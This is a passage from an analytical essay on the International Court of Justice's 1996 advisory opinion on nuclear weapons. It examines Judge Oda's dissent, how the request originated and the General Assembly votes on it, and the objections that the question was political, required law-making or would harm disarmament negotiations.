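But the Court did not say that its opinion would be useful, or how. Its reply amounts to a rule about who decides whether an opinion is useful. It also considered only the Assembly's own needs, although the United Kingdom had asked it to look at the whole organisation. The Court discussed the alleged danger to disarmament talks separately, but not whether an opinion would help other UN bodies. Nor did it respond to the British comparison with earlier requests.

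### Judge Oda's case for declining

Judge Shigeru Oda alone voted against answering the question. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda* (1996), he gave two grounds for his vote, which he called judicial propriety and judicial economy.

His argument from propriety began with the claim that the Assembly could not have expected the Court to say that international law permits nuclear weapons in any circumstance, so it must have expected the opposite answer, that the law never permits them. In his view, the Assembly regarded this as a "legal axiom" and wanted the Court to endorse it. No UN body had used a request for that purpose before, and he doubted that this one counted as a request for an advisory opinion under Article 96 of the Charter.

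Oda supported this with the history of a different proposal, a convention to prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly had repeatedly passed resolutions calling for one since 1982, but support for them had declined and the Conference on Disarmament had never opened negotiations. Oda concluded that a group of states, encouraged by a few non-governmental organisations, had turned to the Court for a breakthrough they could not achieve by diplomacy. He also complained that the request was unclear because it replaced the UN's usual phrase, "use or threat of use", with "threat or use". Some states might have thought that merely possessing or producing nuclear weapons was a threat.

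Oda was probably right about what many of the sponsors hoped for. But his argument leaves out the possibility that nuclear weapons are lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, and the Court's answer was closer to this than to the supposed axiom. Oda himself voted for the finding that there was no comprehensive ban. Although the Assembly already had a view, it still had a reason to ask, because the nuclear powers had denied that its earlier declarations settled the law.

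Oda argued next that there had been no practical need for an answer in 1994. The NPT was based partly on nuclear deterrence. The five nuclear-weapon states had also promised not to use nuclear weapons against states in certain nuclear-free zones, and had given broader assurances to non-nuclear states early in 1995. If they kept their word, they were unlikely to use the weapons.

The assurances of April 1995 and the extension of the NPT that May came after the Assembly's vote in December 1994, so they cannot show that it had no need of advice when it voted. The assurances also concerned states without nuclear weapons, so they did not cover a nuclear war between nuclear powers.

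He also found the Assembly's behaviour contradictory. On 15 December 1994 it had asked the Conference on Disarmament to prepare a convention against the use of nuclear weapons, called for their ultimate elimination, and asked the Court about their legality under existing law. He called this "a caricature of the advisory procedure".

The three resolutions are easier to reconcile than Oda allowed. Egypt had pointed out, in defence of an earlier Assembly resolution, that states often write existing rules into a treaty to end arguments about them. The most plausible practical use of the opinion is in negotiating the proposed convention. If the Court found that the law already prohibited nuclear weapons, negotiators would only have to confirm the ban, and if it found that the law prohibited only some uses, they would know which gaps to fill. Oda quoted a Malaysian delegate who had told the Assembly's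 First Committee that an opinion could "provide the legal and moral parameters" for disarmament initiatives. This gave the Assembly a purpose for requesting the opinion, though a much vaguer one than it had in 1975.

His argument from precedent is harder to answer. He described the advisory function as an exception to a court's normal work, which was why the Court had discretion over it. By his count, the Court had given twenty advisory opinions, twelve of them at the Assembly's request, and only one earlier case had raised a legal question of a general nature. That was the 1951 opinion on reservations to the Genocide Convention. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or modifies part of a treaty, and the question was whether a state still counts as a party if some of the other parties object to its reservation and others do not. The UN Secretary-General, who was responsible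 for the treaty's records, needed an answer to do his job.

Nobody was waiting for the nuclear opinion in this way. Oda therefore thought the Court's record of never using its discretion to refuse a request was irrelevant, because it had never before received one that it could reasonably have refused. This is a fair criticism of the majority, which had cited that record. The earlier requests all had a practical purpose, so the Court's willingness to answer them is weak evidence that it should answer a request that has none.

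Oda's concern about judicial economy was that if the Court answered general questions for which there was no practical need, UN bodies would send it many more, on subjects such as the law of the sea, human rights and the environment. The Court would then have less time for its main task of settling disputes between states, and might turn into a consultative or even a legislative body. His own figures gave little sign of such an increase, since twelve opinions for the Assembly in half a century is about one every four years. But past figures could not settle his worry, which was about the example this opinion would set.

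Oda wrote that he was among the first to hope for the elimination of nuclear weapons, but he believed this was a task for negotiators in Geneva or New York. He voted on each of the Court's findings because the rules did not allow him to abstain, and opposed only the one that left undecided whether nuclear weapons could lawfully be used in extreme self-defence. He did not consider any of the findings a real reply to the Assembly. The one on the duty to negotiate disarmament, for example, only repeated Article VI of the NPT. He thought such an equivocal result would harm the Court's credibility and confirmed that it should have declined to answer.

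### Judge Weeramantry on the value of clear law

Judge Christopher Weeramantry voted to answer the question, but dissented because the Court did not hold, as he did, that every use of nuclear weapons is illegal. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, he answered the claim that an opinion would have no practical effect by saying that clarifying the law is "an end in itself". He added that clear law is more likely to be obeyed than obscure law, and that a sound decision would help create a climate of opinion in which people respect the law.

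He gave apartheid as an example. The South African government had been unlikely to comply with the Court's ruling against it, he wrote, but the ruling had helped create the climate of opinion that brought the system down. If the judges had worried about futility, apartheid might have lasted much longer.

He gave no evidence for this, and it would be difficult to separate the Court's influence from that of sanctions or of resistance inside South Africa. The example also differs from the nuclear case. He seems to have meant the 1971 opinion on Namibia, which told states how to treat South Africa's continued presence there. The UN had already ended South Africa's mandate, and governments needed to know what that decision required of them.

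Weeramantry was answering a slightly different objection from the one raised by the United States and the United Kingdom. They had argued that the Assembly would not be able to use the opinion, while he defended it against the charge that governments would ignore it when making decisions about nuclear weapons. His remarks do suggest a reply to the two states, that a political body may want an authoritative statement of the law to influence governments and public opinion. But if clarifying the law is always a sufficient purpose, no legal question can be pointless, and the Court has no reason to ask whether an opinion would be useful.

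### What is left of the discretion to decline

Paragraph 16 comes close to the same result. If the Assembly alone decides whether it needs an opinion, its vote for the request settles the question, and a state can never succeed by objecting that the opinion would be useless. Egypt went further and said that the only conditions were that the question be legal and fall within the requesting body's jurisdiction. Those conditions determine whether the Court has the power to answer, and if they were the only ones, the Court would have no discretion to decline.

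The Court did not go that far. It kept its discretion to refuse a request but ruled out one reason for refusing. The remaining reasons mostly concern the Court's own work. In another passage that the United Kingdom quoted from Western Sahara, the Court said that it must "remain faithful to the requirements of its judicial character" even when it gives advice. It might therefore refuse if a reply would in effect settle a dispute between two states without their consent, or if it lacked the facts it needed. The judges can assess such problems better than the Assembly can.

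A request that has lost its subject is a more difficult case. Suppose the Assembly asks whether it may admit a certain state to the UN, and the state withdraws its application before the Court replies. The United Kingdom cited Western Sahara for the principle that judges should not give rulings "devoid of object or purpose", which would be a good reason to decline in that case. Read literally, paragraph 16 would leave even that decision to the Assembly. A sensible reading would let the judges check whether a question still has a subject, but not whether the answer is worth having. The nuclear question would have passed that test easily, since the weapons existed and states disagreed about the law.

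## The objection that the question was political

Governments that called the nuclear question political raised at least four objections. They said that its sponsors had political motives, that the question was political in substance however it was worded, and that answering it would weaken the Court's authority. They also said that states had never agreed on a rule about nuclear weapons, so the judges would have to make one.

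These complaints have different legal consequences. If the question was political in substance, the Court had no power to answer it. Bad motives or a risk to the Court's reputation were at most reasons for it to use its discretion to decline. The complaint about law-making concerned the limits of what any court may do, and France and Germany treated it as both a legal barrier and a reason for restraint.

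### How the request came about

The idea of asking the Court came from lawyers. In August 1987 an American and a Soviet lawyers' organisation sponsored a conference in New York, where participants decided to found a worldwide association of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons. They launched it in Stockholm in April 1988 as the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms (IALANA). In The Hague in September 1989, IALANA declared nuclear weapons illegal and appealed to all UN members to help get the General Assembly to request an opinion from the Court. IALANA assumed the answer, since it called for an opinion on "the illegality" of using nuclear weapons.

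In January 1992 IALANA set up the World Court Project with the International Peace Bureau and the physicians' organisation IPPNW. The Peace Bureau organised a meeting in Geneva that May to promote the project, and the campaigners then lobbied governments to propose requests in both the WHO and the General Assembly. The United Kingdom gave this account to discredit the request, but the campaigners do not dispute its outline. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), written by someone closely involved, attributes the opinion to "a civil society campaign" by the same three organisations. The United Kingdom also said that the campaigners claimed to have prepared the written statements that several states submitted in the WHO case.

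The WHO's assembly adopted its request in May 1993. That October the Non-Aligned Movement's coordinating bureau in New York discussed a draft for the General Assembly. The draft was not on the agenda, and members raised it under "Other Matters". Indonesia introduced it on 9 November and withdrew it ten days later, citing progress on disarmament. The Movement's ministers, meeting in Cairo from 31 May to 3 June 1994, decided to reintroduce the draft and put it to a vote.

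Some members of the Movement were unhappy with this. When the draft returned to the Assembly's First Committee, Morocco moved on 18 November that the committee take no action on it. Senegal deplored the use of the Movement's name and said that it could not support the text. On 15 December France moved that the full Assembly take no action, with support from Germany and Hungary. When that motion failed, France proposed deleting the word "urgently", saying that the Court should be free to make its own assessment. Indonesia then moved that the Assembly take no action on the French amendment, so the Assembly never voted on the deletion.

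| Date and body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1994, First Committee | Morocco: no action on the draft | 45 | 67 | 15 | Rejected |
| 18 November 1994, First Committee | The draft request | 77 | 33 | 21 | Adopted |
| 15 December 1994, General Assembly | France: no action on the draft | 58 | 68 | 26 | Rejected |
| 15 December 1994, General Assembly | Indonesia: no action on deleting "urgently" | 61 | 56 | 30 | Adopted |
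| 15 December 1994, General Assembly | The request | 78 | 43 | 38 | Adopted |

The Government of France gave these figures, with references to the UN's meeting records. The British figures are the same, except that a scan of the British statement appears to show 16 abstentions on the French motion. The scan has wrong digits elsewhere, so the two governments may have given the same number.

Between the votes in committee and in the full Assembly, support for the request grew by one vote, opposition by ten and abstentions by seventeen. France pointed out that only about 40 per cent of the UN's 185 members had voted in favour. The United States asked the Court to take into account the states that had not supported the request. Counting abstentions, there were 81, three more than had voted in favour. Although 58 states had wanted to shelve the request, only 43 voted against it, so some governments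 apparently preferred avoiding the question to opposing it.

### Whether the Court should look at motives and votes

France argued that the sponsors had hardly tried to explain why the Assembly needed an opinion. Indonesia relied on the decisions of the Non-Aligned ministers both to oppose the French motion and to defend keeping the word "urgently". France also noted that the Court already had the WHO's question before it, and argued that the sponsors were either insuring themselves against the probable failure of that request or putting pressure on the judges. France saw either motive as a sign of an orchestrated political campaign.

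France nevertheless conceded that, under the Court's case law, political motives are not in themselves a reason to refuse to answer. At the hearing of 1 November 1995, its counsel, Alain Pellet, said that motives could still matter when the Court considered whether answering would be appropriate, according to the record published by the International Court of Justice. France had therefore stopped using motives to contest the Court's jurisdiction, but kept them as an argument that the Court should use its discretion to decline.

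Egypt quoted the Court in reply. In 1948 the Court had said that it was not concerned with the motives behind a request. In 1971 it had said that states disagree about the law in practically every advisory case, and that no one would need its advice if they all agreed. Egypt argued that neither political controversy nor the size of the majority mattered, as long as the Assembly had properly adopted the resolution.

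The International Court of Justice sided with Egypt on both jurisdiction and discretion. In paragraph 13 of its opinion, it said that the political nature of the motives behind the request was irrelevant to its jurisdiction. In the second part of paragraph 16, which deals with compelling reasons for refusing, it said that once the Assembly has adopted a resolution asking for an opinion on a legal question, the Court will not consider the "origins" or the "political history" of the request, or how the votes were distributed.

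Judge Gilbert Guillaume had more doubts. In a separate opinion published with the Court's, he described how IALANA and its partners had worked to get the resolutions passed and to bring anti-nuclear states before the Court. The judges had also received thousands of letters inspired by these groups. He was sure that the pressure had not influenced the Court's deliberations, but he had wondered whether the requests could still be regarded as coming from the assemblies that adopted them. If not, the Court should perhaps have looked behind the votes and dismissed both requests. He decided against this because he hoped that governments were still independent enough to resist pressure groups, and because no state at the hearings had raised the objection. (Britain had come close by describing the campaign in some detail, but it did not ask the Court to treat the request as someone else's.)

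Guillaume relied on a hope, which is a weak basis for a legal conclusion, but the voting figures give his view stronger support. If the campaign had controlled governments, 81 of them would not have declined to vote for its resolution. Campaigners had the idea and may have supplied some of the arguments, but many treaties and national laws begin the same way.

The Court's refusal to consider the origins of the question may be a principle or a way of avoiding an awkward subject. It is certainly convenient, because judges who investigated motives would have to question diplomats about private conversations and decide how much lobbying is too much. The Court gave no reasons for its rule, so the refusal looks more like avoidance than it would have with an explanation.

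There are good reasons for the rule, however. An assembly of 185 states does not have a single motive. France itself quoted Papua New Guinea, which thought that an opinion would help to strengthen the NPT, and Iran, which wanted states to be able to study every means of freeing the world from the nuclear threat. A court that attributed one purpose to all 78 supporters would mostly be choosing whose speech to believe. Judging the request by its vote count would be no better. The UN Charter lets the Assembly take most decisions by a majority of the states voting for or against, and the request won 78 of 121 such votes. It would have fallen three votes short of the two-thirds that the Charter requires for "important questions", but the Assembly did not treat it as one. If the Court had demanded a larger majority, it would have been rewriting the Assembly's rules.

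The same campaign lay behind the requests from the WHO and the General Assembly, yet the Court refused the first and answered the second because the two bodies had different powers under the Charter. A pressure group may persuade governments to pass a resolution, but it cannot expand an organisation's power to request an opinion. This limit protects the Court from misuse more reliably than examining motives would, and judges can apply it without guessing what anyone was thinking.

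The rule also does not force the Court to accept every resolution. If someone had bribed delegates or forged their credentials, the judges could ask whether the Assembly had validly adopted the resolution, because paragraph 16 applies only once the Assembly has made a request. No one suggested such fraud in 1994.

### Whether the question itself was political

France's more careful argument was that the question was political in itself, whatever the sponsors' motives, because they wanted the Court to rule on problems that states had chosen not to settle. In their negotiations, states had deliberately avoided addressing the legality of nuclear weapons. Pellet gave the example of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. According to France, the conference that drafted it had considered only conventional weapons, as the International Committee of the Red Cross had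 suggested. Pellet added that a question does not become legal just because it contains the words "international law".

According to the hearing record of the International Court of Justice, Hartmut Hillgenberg, head of the German foreign ministry's legal department, told the judges on 2 November that they were being asked "a political question in the guise of a legal question". He accepted that the Court often interprets treaties despite their political aspects. But he argued that an answer here could never be confined to existing law, because the Court was really being asked how to shape global security and strategic stability. He also cited NATO's 1991 strategy, which described the fundamental purpose of the alliance's nuclear forces as political.

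In paragraph 13, the International Court of Justice (1996) found that the question met the test from its Western Sahara opinion, because the General Assembly wanted to know whether certain conduct by states was compatible with their legal obligations. The judges said that many questions in international life have political aspects, but that this does not stop them from being legal questions. They quoted the Court's 1980 opinion on moving a WHO regional office out of Egypt, in which it had said that an organisation may particularly need legal advice when political considerations are prominent.

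Germany had a point about the precedents. Several of them concerned the meaning of a particular treaty, while the nuclear question required the Court to look at almost the whole of international law. But the question was still a legal one, and France's claim that the subject had been avoided does not change that. The Assembly, at least, had addressed the subject in its repeated declarations against nuclear weapons. Even if the negotiators of the 1977 treaty left nuclear weapons out of it, they did not repeal the older rules against attacking civilians.

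Germany confuses two meanings of "political" in its argument from NATO strategy. A government may own a weapon for a political purpose, such as deterring an attack, and still be subject to legal rules on how it uses the weapon. Legal rules also apply to how a state uses an army that it keeps mainly to impress its neighbours.

Some questions about nuclear weapons are unsuitable for a court, such as whether deterrence has kept the peace since 1945, because the answer depends on what governments would have done without it. But a judge has rules to apply when asked whether a state under attack may lawfully bomb a city with nuclear weapons. France's statement mixed the two kinds of question. It told the judges that they could not ignore the contribution of deterrence to preventing another world war, and then that it was not their role to assess whether deterrence had helped keep the peace. At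 the hearing, Vice-President Stephen Schwebel asked what established France's claim that its deterrent had helped to maintain world peace.

The International Court of Justice said that it did not intend to pronounce on the policy of deterrence. But when it explained why it could reach no conclusion on extreme self-defence, it said that it could not ignore deterrence, a practice that many states had followed for years. This was still a legal use of the practice, since what states do is part of the evidence for customary law. Even so, the Court's view of the law depended on the policy that France had asked it not to judge.

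Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen gave the fullest answer to the claim that the problem was not one of law. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, he described a conflict between a state's need to defend itself and its duty not to endanger the survival of the human species, and concluded that this conflict was a legal problem. If humanity were annihilated, he wrote, there would be no states, and so no basis for any rights and obligations between them. Courts had never had to consider acts that could have this result, but they could look to the foundations of their own legal systems. In his view, the UN Charter assumed that humanity would survive, though it did not guarantee it.

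This shows that nuclear war matters to international law, but it does not quite show that international law contains an answer. An asteroid impact could also destroy every state without raising a question of legality. The nuclear case is different because states would be choosing to act, and courts regularly judge the choices of states.

### The risk to the Court's authority

The United States warned in one sentence that giving advice on an essentially political matter could undermine the Court's "authority and effectiveness", but did not explain how. Germany's explanation was that governments would use the opinion against each other in negotiations and the Court would seem to have taken sides. The General Assembly was deeply divided, and an opinion would divide it further. Pellet feared that the Court would look like a party to the negotiations and that states would then question its impartiality.

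The concern is reasonable because the Court has no police force and depends on states to respect what it says, particularly when its advice is not binding. If it regularly gave opinions that powerful governments ignored, other governments might conclude that they could ignore them too.

But a refusal would have looked political too. If the Court had used its discretion to decline for the first time, at the urging of three nuclear powers and their allies, many of the states behind the request would have thought it was protecting the strong. Egypt's counsel, Georges Abi-Saab, told the judges that it would be improper to speculate about how different states would receive their opinion, just as it would be with a judgment in a lawsuit. His view is the better one, because a court that adjusts its decisions to their likely reception is acting politically much more directly than one that answers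 a controversial question.

The Court did not discuss whether the opinion could damage its own standing. It said in paragraph 13 that an opinion's political implications were irrelevant to its jurisdiction, and in paragraph 16 that it would not consider the request's origins or how states had voted on it when exercising its discretion. Judge Oda thought that the opinion would damage the Court's standing. Shahabuddeen also saw a problem but drew the opposite lesson, that the Court should have given a definite answer, whichever way it went. He wrote that the Court had agreed to answer the question and had then said that it could not answer its substance, and he did not think that this contradiction could be concealed. His criticism suggests that an unclear opinion may harm the Court's reputation more than a controversial one, though neither he nor the objecting states had evidence of how governments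 would react.

### Whether the judges would have to make law

France and Germany objected that the Court would be making law. They claimed that states had avoided the subject, and argued that if states had never agreed on a rule for nuclear weapons, any rule the Court announced would be its own invention. Pellet said that the sponsors wanted to use the Court to appeal the decisions of political forums where they had failed to get their way, and that it was not the judges' job to make up for a lack of political will. He also argued that the possible circumstances of a nuclear strike were so varied that writing a rule to cover them all would mean creating new law, which is a legislator's job.

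Pellet cited the Court's 1986 judgment in the dispute between Nicaragua and the United States, in which the Court said that international law contains no rules limiting a sovereign state's level of armaments except those that the state accepts. Germany added that states had outlawed chemical and biological weapons by agreement but had done nothing similar for nuclear weapons, preferring to negotiate step by step. Hillgenberg asked the Court to respect this choice as a kind of legislative prerogative, and pointed out that the UN has a separate body, the International Law Commission, to help develop the law.

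The passage from 1986 is less helpful than it looks because it concerns how many weapons a state may have, while the Assembly had asked about threatening or using them. Abi-Saab made this distinction at the hearing, and he also rejected the idea that nuclear weapons needed a ban of their own. He argued that general rules apply to every weapon whose effects they cover, including weapons nobody had imagined when the rules emerged. He cited Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state developing a new weapon to determine whether existing law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Such a review would make little sense if a new weapon were lawful until states specifically banned it.

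The International Court of Justice answered in paragraph 18 that it cannot legislate and that nobody was asking it to. It did not accept the premise that no legal rules applied to nuclear weapons. It added that it states the existing law even when it must specify that law's scope and sometimes note its "general trend".

To some extent, the Court assumed what was in dispute. It rejected the idea that the law contained no relevant rule before it had examined the law, and paragraph 18 gives no example of one. But France and Germany also made an assumption. They wanted the Court to refuse at the outset to answer the question, on the ground that no rule existed, and the Court could not know whether one existed without considering the question.

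In closing, France's representative told the judges that, if they did answer, they could only find that no rule prohibited nuclear weapons where force itself was lawful. Any other conclusion, he said, would require them to legislate. France therefore believed that the Court could state the law, provided it reached the conclusion France favoured. That is a position on the content of the law, and it gives the Court no reason to decline to answer.

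A finding that there is no rule is also a statement of law. France relied on the principle from the 1927 *Lotus* judgment that restrictions on a state's sovereignty cannot be presumed. If that principle applies, a state may do whatever the law does not forbid, so a gap in the law means the act is permitted. Shahabuddeen took the opposite view for acts with such enormous consequences, and held that a state needs authorisation to use nuclear weapons.

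The worry about law-making is most serious in the choice between these two starting points. A judge who finds no specific rule will reach opposite results depending on which one he adopts, and the precedents do not clearly settle which applies to a weapon that could destroy civilisation. The Court avoided the choice by noting that the nuclear powers before it had accepted, or at least not disputed, that humanitarian law restricted what they could do. It therefore saw no need to decide who had to prove what.

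Shahabuddeen thought that the whole dispute could be treated as one about existing law. If international law did not prohibit the effects of nuclear weapons in 1945, the nuclear powers' resistance had since prevented a new ban from forming. If it did prohibit them, the resistance of other states had prevented the ban from lapsing. In both cases, the law of 1945 would still apply, and the judges only had to find out what it was. This reasoning shows that neither side was openly asking for new law. But Shahabuddeen's own argument relied partly on the idea that the ultimate purpose of any legal system is to preserve humanity and civilisation. A sceptical government could reply that judges who reason from such broad purposes have a great deal of freedom, even if they say they are only finding existing law.

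On the most disputed points, the Court made little use of that freedom. Customary law requires both a general practice and a belief that the law demands it. The Court described a tension between an emerging belief among many states that nuclear weapons were unlawful and other states' continuing attachment to deterrence, and found that this tension had kept a specific ban from forming. On extreme self-defence, it said that the current state of the law did not allow a definite conclusion. Legislators would have filled that gap, so the Court's restraint is good evidence that the question did not force it to make law. However, its findings only partly justified its confidence in paragraph 18 that the law contained relevant rules.

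The accusation fits the finding on disarmament better. Article VI of the NPT obliges its parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. The Court read this as a duty to also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, which the text does not expressly say. The Assembly had not asked about Article VI, and Shahabuddeen wrote that its legal implications were not before the Court and could have been the subject of a separate request. He still voted for the finding as a general proposition, and the vote was unanimous.

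## The objection that an answer would harm disarmament talks

At least six governments warned the Court that an opinion could harm disarmament efforts. They were predicting how governments would react to the opinion, so the judges could not test the warning by interpreting a treaty or a precedent.

### The talks under way in 1995

The objecting states had many disarmament efforts to protect. The table lists the main measures that the United Kingdom described to the Court in June 1995, with later details from the hearings that November.

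| Measure | Purpose | Position in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Stops the spread of nuclear weapons and obliges its parties to negotiate on disarmament | The parties extended it indefinitely on 11 May |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | Would ban all nuclear test explosions | The Conference on Disarmament was negotiating it, with a target date of 1996 |
| Fissile material treaty | Would ban producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons | Negotiations had not started |
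| START II | Would cut the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia | Both had signed it and promised to seek ratification in 1995 |
| Security assurances | Tell states without nuclear weapons when the nuclear powers would not attack them, and how they would respond if someone else did | All five nuclear powers gave new assurances on 5 and 6 April |

The NPT was the most urgent of these, because its parties had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Of the 178 parties, 175 attended the conference in New York. They extended the treaty without a vote, since a majority clearly favoured extension. On the same day they agreed on a programme that included the test ban, the fissile material treaty and further cuts in nuclear arsenals. They also said that a binding treaty might one day replace the security assurances.

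Other talks were going well too. African states had recently concluded a treaty to keep their continent free of nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom, the United States and France had announced that they would sign the protocols to a similar treaty for the South Pacific in the first half of 1996.

### How an opinion was supposed to do damage

Britain argued that states had reached these agreements by working on points where their interests coincided, even though they disagreed about whether nuclear weapons were useful or even moral to have. The United States likewise credited the progress to states having "set aside their differences" in favour of practical measures. At the International Court of Justice hearing of 15 November 1995, the British Attorney General, Nicholas Lyell, said that states had sensibly drawn "a veil of constructive silence" over the legality of nuclear weapons, which an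 opinion would remove.

The Government of the United Kingdom then predicted what each possible answer would do:

- If the Court held that possessing nuclear weapons and using them in self-defence could never be lawful, some states might abandon agreements and negotiations that fell short of complete disarmament.
- If it held that their use could be lawful in appropriate circumstances, states outside the existing treaties would have less reason to renounce the weapons.
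- Whatever it held, negotiators might end up debating the opinion instead of the details of the treaties in front of them.

The United Kingdom did not say which states might walk out of the talks in the first case. They could be nuclear powers that refused to negotiate over weapons the Court had just condemned. But the British wording fits non-nuclear states at least as well, because it describes governments that would no longer accept partial measures.

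A ruling that every use of nuclear weapons is illegal could plausibly hold up the test ban treaty. Suppose a non-nuclear state is about to accept the treaty as a useful step when the Court issues such a ruling. Critics at home ask why their government is signing a treaty that lets five countries keep illegal weapons. The government then demands a timetable for disarmament in return for its signature, and the nuclear powers refuse. Because the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, this one government could hold up the whole treaty.

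The first prediction also exaggerated what was at stake. It assumed that the Court might declare the mere possession of nuclear weapons illegal, but the United Kingdom acknowledged later in the same statement that the Assembly had not asked about possession.

The United States also warned that if the Court read a ban on nuclear weapons into treaties on the environment or human rights, it could cause "serious complications" for cooperation on those subjects. Lyell explained that governments would hesitate to join such treaties if judges might later find unexpected obligations in them. This prediction was more precise than the one about disarmament, and the Court could avoid the danger by reading the treaties cautiously. It did so with environmental law, where it found no specific prohibition of nuclear weapons.

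Some non-nuclear states, including Benin, were also sceptical. France quoted Benin's delegate, who had told the Assembly's First Committee in 1994 that disarmament agreements draw their strength more from the parties' acceptance of what they have negotiated than from any legal opinion.

### The withdrawal of the draft in 1993

The objecting states' best evidence came from the sponsors of the request. When Indonesia withdrew the draft in November 1993 to preserve the momentum of the talks, it said recent developments had made the complete elimination of nuclear weapons more likely. The First Committee had adopted consensus resolutions on a test ban and fissile material.

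France argued that the sponsors had thereby recognised that such a request might harm negotiations. This is a fair reading of Indonesia's statement, and the acknowledgement carries more weight than a similar warning from a nuclear power would, because the sponsors wanted an opinion. The sponsors did not explain why the danger had passed a year later. In the preamble to the 1994 resolution, the Assembly noted complaints of slow progress on disarmament, but these came from the 1990 NPT review conference, so the sponsors already knew about them in 1993.

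Still, the withdrawal is better evidence that asking the question could do harm than that answering it could. Indonesia was deciding whether to force a divisive vote in a committee that had just agreed on two important resolutions. Such a vote could have damaged goodwill even if the Court had never replied. Diplomats also like to give a constructive reason for withdrawing a draft, whatever their other reasons.

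By the time of the hearings, the judges could see how disarmament efforts had gone since the Assembly's request. Within five months of the request, the nuclear powers had issued their new assurances and the parties had extended the NPT. In November 1995, Lyell said it was "highly probable" that states would conclude a test-ban treaty within months. The fissile material talks had not started, but he said this had nothing to do with uncertainty about the law.

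Lyell used this record to show that nobody needed an opinion. He pointed out that the request had not been an issue at the NPT conference and that no one there had suggested waiting for the Court. When the Security Council welcomed the assurances, he said, one state from outside the Council mentioned the request and none of the members took it up. (France told the Court that no one had mentioned it at all, and that Malaysia had merely regretted that the Council was setting aside the question of legality.)

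His evidence also weakens the British case. The issue had been in the open for months by then, since the question was before the UN's principal court and 28 states had filed statements on it, yet the talks had continued. This does not refute the prediction, because an actual ruling might have been more disruptive than a pending question. But it greatly weakens what Indonesia said in 1993.

### The opposite prediction

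In its *Written Comments of Egypt on Other Written Statements* (1995), Egypt rejected the whole argument as "pure conjecture". It saw no conflict between a ruling and continued negotiations, particularly if the negotiators could work from an authoritative statement of the law. Egypt argued that a ruling confirming that nuclear weapons were illegal would end a long debate and make it easier for states to carry out their duty to negotiate on disarmament under Article VI of the NPT.

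Other states agreed, according to Lyell's account in the record of the International Court of Justice. Samoa and Nauru wrote that an opinion would give the talks an impetus. They and Malaysia also argued that the Assembly's request showed that the UN considered an opinion valuable for negotiations. New Zealand's Attorney-General relied on the NPT in asking the Court to support an emerging rule of customary law. Counsel for Solomon Islands claimed that those who denied that the NPT bound all states were encouraging non-parties to acquire nuclear weapons. Lyell replied that there was no evidence for this, since the Assembly and the NPT's parties had repeatedly called on every state to join.

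Egypt was speculating too. It said that a statement by the Court "cannot fail to have a positive effect" on negotiations, a more confident forecast than any the United Kingdom made. It also assumed that the Court would declare nuclear weapons illegal. A finding that they are sometimes lawful would not have had the effect Egypt described, and an unclear finding would hardly have ended the debate.

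The history of chemical and biological weapons supports Egypt's position better than Egypt's own argument did. The United Kingdom listed the treaties on these weapons to show that states ban weapons by explicit agreement. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of these weapons in war but left states free to own them. Later treaties banned possession of biological weapons in 1972 and of chemical weapons in 1993. Governments were therefore able to negotiate disarmament, though slowly, after the law had prohibited the weapons' use.

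The comparison with the 1925 ban is limited because states had accepted that ban voluntarily, and many had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. If the Court had ruled against nuclear weapons, it would have declared several governments' main means of defence illegal over their objections, and those governments might have reacted very differently.

### The Court's answer in paragraph 17

The International Court of Justice dealt with the objection in one short paragraph of its opinion. It accepted that its conclusions, whatever they were, would matter to the debate in the General Assembly and add a new element to the negotiations, but it considered any further effect a matter of judgment. The Court had heard opposite predictions and saw "no evident criteria" for preferring one to the other, so it could not treat the alleged harm as a compelling reason to decline to answer.

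This reply was modest because it left open whether an answer would harm the talks. The judges had said that the sponsors' motives were irrelevant, but they did not say the same of harm to negotiations. If they had thought such harm irrelevant, they would not have needed to compare the predictions. A state with much better evidence could therefore still hope to succeed with this objection, although the Court has since used the same reasoning to reject it in other cases.

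Paragraph 17 is weak because the Court hardly seems to have looked for criteria, though some fairly obvious ones were available. The judges could have considered whether any negotiating state had said it would leave, whether any draft treaty depended on keeping the legal question open, and whether earlier opinions had disrupted talks. They put written questions to governments during the hearings, so they could have asked the United Kingdom which states it had in mind.

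On the evidence before the Court, these criteria would mostly have counted against the objection. When the United Kingdom, the United States and France made this argument in their written statements, they neither said that they would leave any of the talks themselves nor identified a treaty provision that would fail if the Court gave its view of the law. The British and American predictions were hedged with words such as "might" and "could".

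Lyell told the judges that the United States and Russia, which held the great majority of the world's nuclear weapons, had both denied that an opinion would help their negotiations. This is a weaker claim than saying that an opinion would harm them. Russia, which like the United States still had to ratify START II, had asked the Court to refuse only the WHO's request, so it was apparently willing to accept an answer to the Assembly.

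### Whether an opinion could be both useless and harmful

Egypt's charge of paradox fails if "useless" means only that an opinion would bring no benefit, because such an opinion could still harm disarmament talks.

An opinion could not be both useless and harmful to the talks if "useless" means that it would have no effect, and some opponents of the request came close to saying it would have none. Morocco's delegate told the First Committee that an opinion would change little in practice, because only negotiated treaties had ever limited or banned weapons. If he was right, an opinion would not endanger the talks. France made both claims in a single passage, writing that even if the opinion could have no direct legal or practical consequence, any answer could only have negative consequences for the negotiations.

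The word "direct" keeps France's argument consistent. An opinion binds no one, but governments can quote it against each other and become more stubborn as a result. France did not explain why this indirect influence could only be bad. A government whose opponents quote the Court might instead decide that its position has become too embarrassing to defend and make a concession.

The British argument about silence does offer an explanation. Two neighbours who disagree about who owns the drive between their houses might stop arguing and agree on who parks there on which days. If a judge then rules on who owns it, the winner may see no reason to go on sharing it. The ruling would upset the arrangement because both neighbours could accept sharing only while ownership was uncertain.

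But a ruling can also help neighbours who have not yet reached an agreement, because neither can keep holding out in the hope that the law is on their side. In 1995 some of the nuclear negotiations resembled a dispute already settled, and others one still open. The NPT was a settled arrangement that governments might reopen, while the fissile material talks had not begun, so a ruling could do them less harm.

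### Whether the argument proves too much

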